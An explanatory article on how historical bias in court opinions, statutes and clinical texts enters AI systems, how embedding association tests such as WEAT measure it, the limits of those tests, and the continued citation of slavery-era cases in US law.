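# Historical bias in the legal, ethical and clinical texts used to build AI systems, and how it is audited

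## The texts that shape AI judgments, and how text becomes numbers

Historical bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is real unequal treatment that a model learns from documents that record it accurately. It matters most for systems that advise on law, medicine or ethics. Those systems learn partly from the documents of courts, legislatures and hospitals, which have at various times treated people unjustly and kept careful records of it. Auditors look for the bias both in the documents and in the numbers a computer turns them into.

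Normative text sets out how to treat or judge people, or records an institution doing so. A legal example is *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from enslaved Africans were not citizens. A medical example is a doctor's note on how far to believe a patient's report of pain and what to prescribe. In ethics, an example might be a set of short scenarios that paid annotators have marked right or wrong.

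A corpus is a collection of texts that developers use to train, adapt or inform an AI system, and large corpora contain a lot of normative text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of openly licensed text for training language models. The collection includes 40 million pages of US court decisions spanning 365 years, House of Commons debates since 1918, federal regulations, medical articles, and books from before 1929. Open licensing tilts such a collection towards older texts, since many books are free to use only because they are old.

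Ordinary web text is also full of prejudice, but it lacks the authority of court opinions. A past decision can be precedent, which later courts follow in similar cases. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, trace the authority of law more generally to the public processes that produce it. They survey proposals to build AI systems around legal rules because law has this authority. But it also makes an unjust text dangerous as training material. A model that learns legal reasoning by imitating opinions may get no separate signal about which ones are unjust, so it can learn an old injustice as the correct answer. Kolt and colleagues say a well-designed system should refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide. They find the answer less obvious when a law is not openly immoral but reflects existing inequalities, which AI systems might then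 magnify.

Official injustice is also hard to detect from its wording. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text. They tried four toxicity filters, which score text from 0 to 1 for offensiveness, on sentences from the Supreme Court. The central holding of *Dred Scott* scored between 0.26 and 0.54. A sentence from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the court quoted a ban on interracial marriage to strike it down, scored higher on every filter, from 0.52 to 0.94. A developer who deleted documents scoring above some cutoff could therefore remove *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. These are single sentences, and Henderson and colleagues suspect that archaic language accounts for part of the low score, but such language is common in old texts.

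When courts and legislatures correct the law, they usually issue a new document, and the old one stays in the archive. In a corpus without labels, law that is no longer in force looks the same as current law. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, keeps claims from overruled precedents, including morally repugnant ones, and labels them so that a model can learn that they are no longer law.

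Some evidence suggests that models still apply superseded rules. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems, including GPT-5.2, on 60 legal cases. They scored 80 to 100 percent on two sets of cases about settled contract doctrine, but 50 to 70 percent on ten cases about an Indian statute amended in 2018 and related developments, often reproducing the reasoning from before the amendment. With only ten cases, each answer moves a score by ten points, and the lower scores may simply reflect that recent law is rarer in the training text. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models were also less accurate at identifying overruled precedents in the oldest group of cases, from 1810 to 1881, though that group held only 17 of the 236 pairs.

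### Four routes into a system

Normative text enters an AI system through pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval or written rules. The route determines what happens when somebody later amends, withdraws or corrects the text.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous corpus of text. Each error slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. After trillions of tokens, the corpus remains in the model only as an effect spread across those weights. Repealing a statute or deleting a court opinion from the corpus therefore doesn't change the finished model unless the developer trains it again. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge stored in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its origin. An auditor who finds a biased answer can seldom identify the court opinion that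 caused it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen corpus. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes one example, LegalBERT, a general language model that its developers trained for another million steps on 3,446,187 US decisions dating from 1965 onwards. Specialists often call this continued pretraining, and reserve "fine-tuning" for training on labelled examples or on people's ratings of answers. A correction to the legal corpus takes effect only when the developer repeats this stage. Repeating it takes less computation than training a new model from scratch, but the model keeps whatever it absorbed in its original pretraining.

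Retrieval keeps the text outside the model's weights. When a question arrives, software fetches relevant documents from a store and gives them to the model to use in its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which popularised the method, showed that replacing the stored documents can change a model's answers without retraining it. The test covered 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The same model named the 2016 leaders correctly 70 percent of the time with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia in the store, and the 2018 leaders 68 percent of the time with a 2018 copy. When the copies were swapped, accuracy fell to 12 percent for the 2016 leaders and 4 percent for the 2018 leaders.

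Law works the same way, with more at stake. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested language models on Thai court decisions and gave them either the statute in force on the day of the decision or the current one. In one case a woman had died without spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. Given the statute as it stood in 2014, the model answered no, as the court had. Given the text as amended in 2015, the same model answered yes. (Someone asking about a death today would need the newer text, so neither version is right for every question.)

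Replacing the statutes in a document store still leaves outdated law in it if the store also holds past decisions that cite that law. Of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, 50.7 percent cite law that has since changed. A tool for searching current law also helped only the models that used it, which recovered part of their lost score.

Written rules are much shorter texts that state how a developer wants the system to behave. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Kolt and colleagues report that the original constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Developers use such rules during training to judge and improve the model's answers, and a rule revised for this purpose has no effect until they train the model again. They can also put rules in the system prompt, the instructions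 that precede a conversation, where an edit takes effect from the next conversation. Changing a prompt is far quicker and cheaper than changing pretraining, but the model's weights still reflect the texts used in earlier training.

### Historical, representation and measurement bias

"Biased data" can refer to several problems that need different fixes. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) distinguishes seven sources of harm in machine learning, three of which arise as people produce and collect the data.

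Historical bias arises even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the world was unequal. Suresh and Guttag give the example of language data in which "nurse" tends to appear near words for women and "engineer" near words for men. The text may describe the workforce of its decade fairly accurately, but a system that uses this pattern to judge a job applicant still does harm.

Representation bias occurs when a dataset leaves out some groups of people or includes too few of their members. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, used more than 12 million US opinions dating back to 1650, but their main corpus left out tribal courts. They aimed to list 200 surnames for each racial group, each appearing in at least 300 opinions. They found only 46 Native American and Alaskan surnames, even after lowering the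 threshold to 30 opinions.

Measurement bias arises when a recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the thing of interest. Crime-prediction tools often use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests, so the data overstate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods. Similarly, in medicine, using "diagnosed with a condition" to mean "has the condition" fails for groups whose illnesses doctors miss more often.

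Real documents mix these kinds of bias. A hospital's pain records might accurately show that doctors gave one group less relief, understate how many in that group were ill, and omit everyone who never reached the hospital. Distinguishing the biases is still useful because they need different remedies, as Suresh and Guttag show with two imagined projects. A medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women adds more records of women, and the model improves. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that underrates women, but it fails because the labels are human ratings that already undervalue women, and the new data contain more of the same ratings. Adding data doesn't fix historical bias either, because another million opinions from the same courts would repeat the same pattern. Suresh and Guttag note, however, that a developer might counter historical bias by deliberately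 over- or under-sampling, so that the training data no longer mirror the unequal world.

Accuracy therefore doesn't rule out historical bias, but calling something historically biased requires a moral premise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where something relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". A statistical test can show that two groups fare differently in a corpus, but it cannot establish that the difference is unjust, so someone has to argue for that.

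### From neighbouring words to lists of numbers

Computers compare texts by comparing numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or document, computed so that items used in similar ways get similar lists. The simplest way to compute one for a word is to count how often each of a chosen set of context words appears within a few words of it in the corpus.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the only context words are "she" and "he". Near "nurse" they appear 12 and 5 times, near "engineer" 5 and 12 times, and near "daughter" 24 and 7 times. Each word is now a pair of numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows **a** and **b** point in the same direction:

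$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

For "nurse" (12, 5) and "daughter" (24, 7), the top line is 12 × 24 + 5 × 7 = 323. The arrows have lengths 13 and 25, so the bottom line is 13 × 25 = 325 and the cosine is 323/325, or 0.99. For "engineer" and "daughter", the same calculation gives 204/325, or 0.63. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of frequency, so it does not matter that "daughter" has more neighbours. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Raw counts are never negative, so their cosines cannot be negative either, but the embeddings used in practice contain negative numbers and can have cosines below zero.

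Practical methods replace the two context words with a whole vocabulary and compress the result into a few hundred numbers. Matthews and colleagues used word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns the numbers instead of tallying them. It starts each word with arbitrary values, then moves through the text and adjusts them so that they better predict the word's actual neighbours (here, up to ten places away) and are worse at predicting words drawn at random. This produced 300 numbers for every word that occurred at least 30 times. The procedure does not register approval or disapproval, so when the judges in *Loving* quoted the marriage ban, they supplied the same neighbouring words as the statute itself. The best-known audit method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), works by comparing cosines.

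A word embedding of this kind gives each word one list of numbers, whatever its meaning in a given place, so "Virginia" has the same list whether it names a judge or the state. Legal Latin causes a similar problem. *Pro hac vice* means "for this time only", which can't be worked out from the separate words, so Matthews and colleagues joined common phrases into single units before training. Contextual embeddings, which language models have used since the late 2010s, solve the problem by computing a new list for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, so "sentence" gets a different list near "ten years" than near "comma". An auditor therefore no longer has a single list for "nurse" to examine, and the result can depend on the sentences chosen for the test.

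Document embeddings condense a whole sentence, passage or opinion into a single list of numbers. George and Sayer (2026), in *From Punishment to Protection*, used them to group 60,470 US appellate opinions on juvenile justice, from 1970 to 2025, into 182 topics, although 45 percent of the opinions fitted none. Retrieval systems commonly use the same kind of embedding. The software embeds the question, compares it with the stored passages and passes the closest ones to the model, so wording helps determine which documents the model receives. George and Sayer found that judicial vocabulary changes so much from decade to decade that opinions from the 1970s and the 2020s may discuss the same legal question in quite different words. A lawyer who phrases a query in an older era's terms may therefore get opinions from that era.

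## Measuring associations in an embedding space

An association test measures whether words for one group lie closer to words for a chosen set of qualities or outcomes than words for another group do. One such test, WEAT, is modeled on a test from psychology, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. In the IAT, a person sorts words as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, women's names share a key with words about family, and men's names share the other key with words about careers. A later round swaps the pairing. Psychologists take faster sorting in the first round as a sign that the person links women with family and men with careers, though they still argue over what the difference in speed measures.

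Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used the psychologists' word lists but measured cosine similarity in a word embedding instead of people's reaction times. *Science* published the work in 2017.

### From four word lists to an effect size

To run WEAT, an auditor chooses four lists of words. Two lists of target words stand for the groups, for example women's names and men's names. Two lists of attribute words stand for the qualities or outcomes, for example family words and career words. For each target word *w*, the auditor averages its cosine similarity to the words in one attribute list, *A*, and subtracts its average similarity to the words in the other, *B*:

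$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

Suppose "Amy" has an average cosine of 0.45 with the family words and 0.15 with the career words. Its association score is the difference, 0.30. A name with averages of 0.85 and 0.55 would have the same score.

The effect size *d* compares the scores of the two groups of target words, *X* and *Y*:

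$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The denominator of the effect size is the standard deviation of all the target words' scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. In an invented example, two women's names score 0.30 and 0.10 and two men's names score −0.10 and −0.30. The women's names average 0.20 and the men's −0.20, so the numerator is 0.40. The four scores average zero and their squares add up to 0.20. The population standard deviation divides that sum by four before taking the square root, which gives 0.224 and an effect size of 1.79. The sample standard deviation divides by three instead, which gives 0.258 and an effect size of 1.55. Caliskan and colleagues write only "std-dev" in their formula, so anyone comparing two audits needs to find out which version each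 auditor used. With 16 names instead of four, the two versions differ by about 3 percent.

When *d* is calculated with the population standard deviation and the groups are of equal size, it lies between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 when all the words in one group share one score and all the words in the other share a lower one. An effect size of 1.79 is therefore close to the maximum, but it measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart their scores are. If every score in the example were a hundred times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.79, although the highest and lowest scores would differ by less than 0.01. It therefore makes sense to report the raw difference as well.

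*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a large effect size may also be a chance artefact of how the embeddings lie in the space. The permutation test checks for this. The auditor pools the target words and splits them into two sets of the original size in every possible way. For each split, the auditor subtracts the sum of the second set's scores from the sum of the first set's. The p-value is the share of splits with a result at least as large as the result for the original two sets.

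Four names allow only six splits, with results of 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0, −0.4 and −0.8. The real split is the one that gives 0.8, so the p-value is one in six, or 0.17. Four words can never produce a lower p-value than that, so the example supports no conclusion about significance, however large its effect size. (Caliskan and colleagues' formula counts only the splits with a strictly larger result. Here that would make the p-value zero, which is absurd for four words.)

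Longer lists solve this problem. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 splits, so the smallest possible p-value drops below 0.0001. Twenty on each side allow about 138 billion, which is too many to try, so auditors test a random sample. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) sampled 100,000 splits.

### What the first tests found

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on embeddings that GloVe's developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe, like word2vec, learns from which words occur near each other. Because the embeddings and word lists both came from other people, Caliskan and colleagues made few choices that could have shaped the result.

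The embeddings reproduced a range of associations that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as flowers lying closer to pleasant words than insects did. But European American names also lay closer to pleasant words than African American names. Three of the tests concerned gender:

| Association | People who took the IAT | Effect size in people | Effect size in WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
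| Women's names with family, men's names with careers | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Female words with arts, male words with mathematics | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Female words with arts, male words with science | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Caliskan and colleagues point out that the two columns do not share a scale, because the IAT measures variation among people and WEAT measures variation among words. The first row therefore does not show that web text is more than twice as biased as the public. In the two arts tests, the researchers swapped the roles of the lists, treating the school subjects as targets and the gender words as attributes. Swapping can change the result, because WEAT divides by the spread of the target words' scores and shuffles only the target words.

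*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) raises another doubt about comparing WEAT with the IAT. Text contains both views people state openly and associations they don't notice, so WEAT measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. This is a serious problem for a psychologist but matters less to someone auditing court opinions or medical notes, since a model can learn an association whether or not the writer was aware of it.

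Caliskan and colleagues also scored 50 occupations by how much closer each lay to female words than to male words in the embeddings. These scores correlated with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 at 0.90. When they repeated all their tests on word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, they again found large and statistically significant effects.

### Directions, distances and sentences

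Some researchers instead measure these associations by finding a direction in the space that represents the difference between two groups. The auditor takes pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she" and subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair. If the differences point roughly the same way, their shared direction can serve as a gender axis, and a word's cosine with that axis is its gender score. Researchers usually extract the axis with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. An axis can also represent other contrasts. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study that placed 20 social categories, including Muslims and unemployed people, on an axis from good to bad.

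WEAT is closely related to this method. If every embedding has a length of one, a word's association score equals the dot product (the numerator of the cosine formula) of its embedding and the difference between two averages, the average embedding of list *A* minus the average embedding of list *B*.

Principal component analysis returns a leading direction for any set of word pairs, whether or not that direction is meaningful. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, trained embeddings on New York Times articles and found one dominant direction among the gender pairs. When they shuffled the pairs, so that each male word was paired with an arbitrary female one, no single direction dominated, as one would hope. But for social class pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest", the leading direction explained more of the variation after shuffling than before. Before using a "class axis", an auditor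 should at least check which words lie at its two ends.

Another method uses distance. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, averaged the embeddings of each group's words to get one point per group, **v**₁ and **v**₂. For every word *m* in a neutral list *M*, such as a list of occupations, they compared the straight-line distances to the two points:

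$$\sum_{m\in M}\left(\lVert\mathbf{v}_m-\mathbf{v}_1\rVert-\lVert\mathbf{v}_m-\mathbf{v}_2\rVert\right)$$

A positive total means that the neutral words lie closer to the second group. The choice between straight-line distance and cosine matters little. In eight comparisons in Garg and colleagues' 2017 preprint, the two versions of the measure correlated at 0.97 or higher.

With contextual embeddings, the auditor also has to supply a context for each word. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version of WEAT that puts the target and attribute words into sentence templates, so that every word has the same context. Sentence-level tests compare embeddings of whole short sentences. Template sentences look nothing like a judge's or a doctor's prose, where a model may represent the same word differently. The type of word also affects the result. Antoniak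 and Mimno cite work on contextual embeddings in which names and pronouns yielded different group directions, and the supposed gender direction sometimes captured age.

### Checking the measure against the census

An effect size describes the embedding, so Garg and colleagues used US census data to test whether such scores also track anything outside it. For each occupation, they compared the embedding bias with women's share of the jobs. They used nine embeddings, each trained on American books and other texts from one decade between the 1910s and the 1990s, and a newer one trained on Google News.

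In the Google News embedding, the bias scores and the 2015 employment figures had an r² of 0.499, so a straight line through the data accounts for about half of the variation. Occupations with similar numbers of women and men had scores close to zero. The relationship also held in every decade of the historical embeddings, though r² fell as low as 0.123. The average bias score across occupations followed employment more closely, moving steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those jobs grew.

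A given score corresponded to about the same percentage of women in an occupation whichever decade the text came from, which is the most useful result for auditing old texts. A single line fitted to all the decades together had an r² of 0.236, and adding a separate term for each year raised it only to 0.298. But an r² between 0.1 and 0.3 leaves most of the differences between occupations unexplained, so these embeddings are a better guide to how far a decade's writing leaned towards men overall than to which jobs it treated as male. Garg and colleagues also caution against reading much into the rank of a single word.

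The strength of the match depends on the set-up. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90, which corresponds to an r² of 0.81, far above the other team's 0.499. Both teams used employment figures for 2015, but their embeddings, formulas and lists of occupations differed.

The evidence is weaker for ethnicity than for gender. Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent ethnic groups. Their scores predicted the share of Hispanic workers in an occupation with an r² of 0.279, but the r² for Asian workers was only 0.065. They could not include Black Americans, a large gap for research on American legal history, because the most common surnames of Black and white Americans overlap too much.

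Employment explains only part of the gender associations in the embeddings. In the historical embeddings, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men lay closer to the words for men. Garg and colleagues also compared the Google News scores with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings matched the scores better than employment did, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452. When the team removed what employment explained from both the ratings and the scores, the remainders still correlated at 0.811. So the text reflected both the unequal workforce, which is historical bias in the strict sense, and stereotypes that went beyond it. An association score combines the two, and separating them takes outside data such as a census.

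Surveys of attitudes gave similar support. Researchers had asked Princeton students about their stereotypes of Chinese people in 1933 and again in 1969. Changes in the students' answers predicted changes in the embeddings over the same period, with an r² of 0.472.

### Word lists, word frequency and chance

The most persistent objection to association tests is that the auditor picks the words. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier bias research, often without checking whether the lists suited the new corpus. Some lists already contained the bias they were meant to detect. One list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". Another, for domestic work, included "mom", so using it to test whether words for women lie close to words for domestic work would be partly circular.

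To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would have depended on which list they picked. The permutation test does not protect against this, because it only shuffles the words already on the lists.

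The problem is probably worse for normative text. A common list of unpleasant words includes "jail" and "cancer". "Jail" is an ordinary word in court opinions, and "cancer" in medical records is a diagnosis that may be more common in one group only because its members are older. Auditors of legal corpora have therefore adapted WEAT's lists to legal language.

Defenders of the tests can reply that the main findings hold when the words are changed. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the short attribute lists with much larger ones from LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into categories. European American names again scored as more pleasant than African American names, but an additional test found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generates its tests automatically from the embedding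 and a list of names, without hand-picked words. Online workers judged that the resulting associations largely matched human stereotypes. The method can also find biases that experts might overlook. An American expert, for example, might never think to test Indian surnames for caste.

This is a good reply for the racial finding, which several independent sets of words support, but not for a result that rests on a single list. Most of this work used web pages and news, so it provides little evidence of how stable a test would be on court opinions or medical notes.

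Word frequency can also distort measured associations. Cosine similarity cancels out its effect in simple counts, but trained embeddings can retain some of it. Antoniak and Mimno cite research from 2019 showing that WEAT requires the paired words to be about equally frequent, and that someone could choose word lists to get the result they want. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites the same research as proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The remedy is to match the word lists for frequency and report the counts.

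That remedy is hard to apply when a corpus rarely mentions one of the groups. In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) studied Caribbean newspapers, mostly from 1770 to 1870, when slavery shaped the region. Their software found about 601,000 mentions of people but could identify only 8,525 of them, or 1.4 percent, as non-white. The newspapers seldom named non-white people, and no list of common non-white names from the period seems to exist. Borenstein and colleagues therefore used the names of African, Caribbean and European countries to represent the groups. These names were the attribute words in their version of WEAT, and the target words represented concepts such as crime and lawfulness. As a result, the test measured how the newspapers wrote about places, which is at best a rough proxy for how they wrote about people.

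Training also introduces chance variation. Word2vec starts from random values, so two runs on the same corpus can give a word different nearest neighbours. Borenstein and colleagues trained each type of embedding five times and measured how much each word's 20 nearest neighbours overlapped between runs. The most stable embeddings were not the ones that best handled the newspapers' archaic and badly scanned text, so the team had to compromise. Antoniak and Mimno addressed a related source of chance, the selection of documents, by resampling each corpus 20 times and training a new embedding on each sample.

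A company that has already built an embedding into its product needs to measure only that embedding's bias. But someone who claims that a *corpus* is biased should train several embeddings on it and report the range of results, since a single result might be due to chance.

### What still holds for modern text embeddings

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) found no agreed standard for the evidence needed to trust a bias measure. Since then, many developers have moved from word embeddings to document embeddings. WEAT's arithmetic still works on these, as on any lists of numbers, but it is less certain what it means for two document embeddings to be "close".

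*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) treats the similarity of two documents as the sum of three parts: one from what the documents are about, one from incidental features that the researcher can observe, such as language or publisher, and one from features that nobody has recorded. Researchers want to measure only the first. The other two affect the result partly because developers often train models on examples from one source at a time. The models are then rarely trained to place texts from different sources relative to each other, so each source can end up in its own region of the space.

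Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models, partly on legal text. They took summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and the legal database LexisNexis, and used each summary to search for the other source's summary of the same case. The models ranked the matching summary first only 18 to 31 percent of the time. After the team mathematically removed information about the source from the embeddings, the figure rose to between 31 and 41 percent. With summaries of Swiss court decisions in German and French, one model's embeddings varied most along a direction that separated the two languages almost perfectly.

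Differences in document format can make association tests on documents misleading. Suppose most of a collection's opinions about women come from family courts and most of those about men from criminal courts. Opinions about men might then lie closer to a set of passages about dangerousness just because both follow the format of a criminal judgment. The difference would be real, and statistically significant in a permutation test, but it would not show how judges treat women and men. The auditor would have to compare opinions from the same kind of court, or embed the same passage twice with only the person's gender changed.

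Even without such distortions, similarity as measured by a model may differ from similarity as judged by the people who rely on it. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) devised a direct check in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*. They gave experts 20 short statements at a time, for example about the causes of problems in the Danish welfare system, and asked them to arrange the statements on a canvas with similar ones close together. The team then took the statements three at a time and recorded which of two the expert had placed nearer to the third. Distances in an embedding can be compared in the same way, so the team could score a model as they would another expert. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected from guessing, and −1 means perfect disagreement.

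The tests covered 32 embedding models. On the Danish statements, the models' agreement with the experts was 18 to 27 percentage points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. In a second study, which used English descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI, the gap was 16.1 points. Existing benchmarks did not predict the gap, so a high rank on a public leaderboard is no substitute for comparing a model with experts. The disagreements also had practical effects, as models that agreed more with the experts generally sorted the statements into better groups (rank correlation 0.86).

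Each study had only six experts, and five of the six Danish ones worked at the same think tank. Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately chose small, specialised panels to capture how one professional community sees its subject. A panel of judges, for example, could reveal that an embedding misses a legal distinction. But if the judges share an old prejudice, an embedding that has learned it will match their judgments more closely and so score better.

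A measured association may still cause harm even if it matches the experts' judgments poorly. Retrieval software commonly ranks passages by these same similarities, so a consistent difference between groups can change which documents a model receives, even when no lawyer or doctor would recognise the difference as meaningful. A separate test is needed to find out whether this changes the model's decision.

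## Bias in court opinions, statutes and legal embeddings

Judges still cite some court opinions as precedent that are nearly two centuries old. In 1848, for example, the Maryland Court of Appeals struck down the will of John Townshend, who had come to believe that God would punish him unless he freed the people he enslaved and left them his property. His relatives argued that this was a delusion, and the court agreed. *Townshend v. Townshend* was one of the first American appellate decisions to recognise the "insane delusion" rule, which lets courts set aside parts of a will that result from a delusion. Courts across the United States still apply the rule, and a Maryland court cited *Townshend* itself in 2007. According to *The Precedential Weight of Slavery* (Simard, 2023), concern about slaveholders freeing people probably influenced the decision. Courts of the period often blocked attempts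 to free enslaved people because they saw free Black people as a threat to the social order.

*Citing Slavery*, a 2020 paper by Justin Simard, a law professor at Michigan State University, identified hundreds of opinions from the previous three decades that cited slave cases, meaning cases in which enslaved people were parties or the property in dispute. The opinions came from 30 states and the District of Columbia, nearly every federal court of appeals, and the US Supreme Court. They covered contracts, property, evidence, civil and criminal procedure, torts and the interpretation of statutes. In 1994, for example, the Supreme Court of Mississippi cited a case about the inheritance of enslaved people to show that a contract to leave property by will is valid, although the contract in the older case would be invalid today. About 80 percent of the modern opinions that relied on slave cases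 did not mention slavery.

Judges can also draw on slavery-era statutes. In 2023 a Virginia judge had to decide whether a divorced couple's frozen embryos were "goods or chattels" that a court could divide between them. The judge interpreted the modern wording using the state's 1849 code, in which the equivalent provision covered slaves as well as goods, as the law librarian Barbara Engstrom recounts in an article also called *Citing Slavery* (2023).

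Simard objects to these citations on legal as well as moral grounds. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, arguably overturned many of the decisions. Simard also argues that a ruling on the sale of human beings is a poor authority for what justice requires, even if its reasoning might still persuade. Will Baude and Stephen Sachs replied on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that many slave cases have no less authority than other cases. Lawyers cite *Pulliam v. Osborne*, for instance, on which creditors have priority after winning in federal court. Their reply is convincing for a rule about creditors, which would be the same if the debtor had owned only cattle. It is less convincing for *Townshend*, where the judges had to decide whether a man's wish to free enslaved people was sane. Ziff (2023), responding to Simard, compares the law to a novel in which each author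 adds a chapter. A new author may treat some earlier passages as mistakes but still has to build on the text as a whole.

Auditors of a legal corpus have to take a position on this dispute, because it determines whether they treat only a handful of notorious opinions as suspect or thousands.

### Missing warnings

Lawyers check whether a precedent is still good law with a citator, a service that records how later courts treated each case. Free Law Project (2025) is building one to flag cases that later courts have questioned, criticised or overruled. Such a system can flag a slave case only if a later judge has objected to it, and judges seldom do. When Simard wrote in 2020, neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis, the main commercial databases, flagged slave cases as questionable. NPR's *Slave cases are still cited as good law across the U.S.* (2023) reported that Simard had begun lobbying both companies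 for a warning symbol.

The editors of the Bluebook, the standard American guide to legal citation, did respond with a new rule, reprinted in WisBlawg's *Bluebook Revises Rule for Citing Cases Involving Enslaved Persons* (2021). Under the rule, writers add "(enslaved party)" to a citation if an enslaved person was a party to the case, and "(enslaved person at issue)" if an enslaved person was the subject of the dispute. Simard told NPR that by June 2023 the labels had appeared about 70 times in secondary sources and four judges had used them.

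These labels are of limited use to an AI developer because they appear only in documents written since the rule changed, by authors who follow it, and mark only direct citations. A model trained mainly on older opinions is therefore trained on text that cites *Townshend* as ordinary law. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that some opinions in *Pile of Law* may rely on precedents from discriminatory legal regimes. They left the text unfiltered, partly because a legal model has to interpret the civil rights cases that discuss those regimes.

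### What the published counts measure

Published figures on slave cases range from a few thousand to a million because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 11,000 | Cases about enslaved people in the appellate reports of the 15 slave states before emancipation | Estimate from published reports |
| More than 12,000 | Slave cases that Simard's team has identified | Count |
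| More than 40,000 | Cases the team has found that cite a slave case | Count |
| 75,000 to 110,000 | All US cases that cite a slave case directly | Estimate from 200 cases |
| About 1,000,000 | Cases that cite a case that cites a slave case | Estimate from 200 cases |
| 18 percent | Share of published US cases that are slave cases or within two citations of one | Estimate from 200 cases |

The two team counts come from Simard's 2024 article for The Conversation, and the estimates based on 200 cases come from *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*.

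News reports have sometimes mixed these figures up. NPR described the million as cases that use slave cases to support their arguments, but Simard's estimate is for cases that cite those cases. Associated Press' *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025) reported "more than 7,000 direct citations", far fewer than the team's 40,000, and did not explain the number. It may be a mistake, since Giving Compass had earlier given more than 7,000 as the number of slave *cases* the team had found. A lecture announcement that DRE (2022) posted on the Legal History Blog put the share at 13 percent, not 18.

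To make the estimates, Simard drew 200 slave cases at random and looked up their citations in the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's free collection of nearly seven million US decisions. Later courts had cited each case 8.6 times on average. At that rate, 11,000 slave cases would have about 95,000 citations, which is within the published range. The 200 cases also led to 19,798 others at the second step. Simard multiplied this number by 55, the ratio of 11,000 to 200, to get roughly a million.

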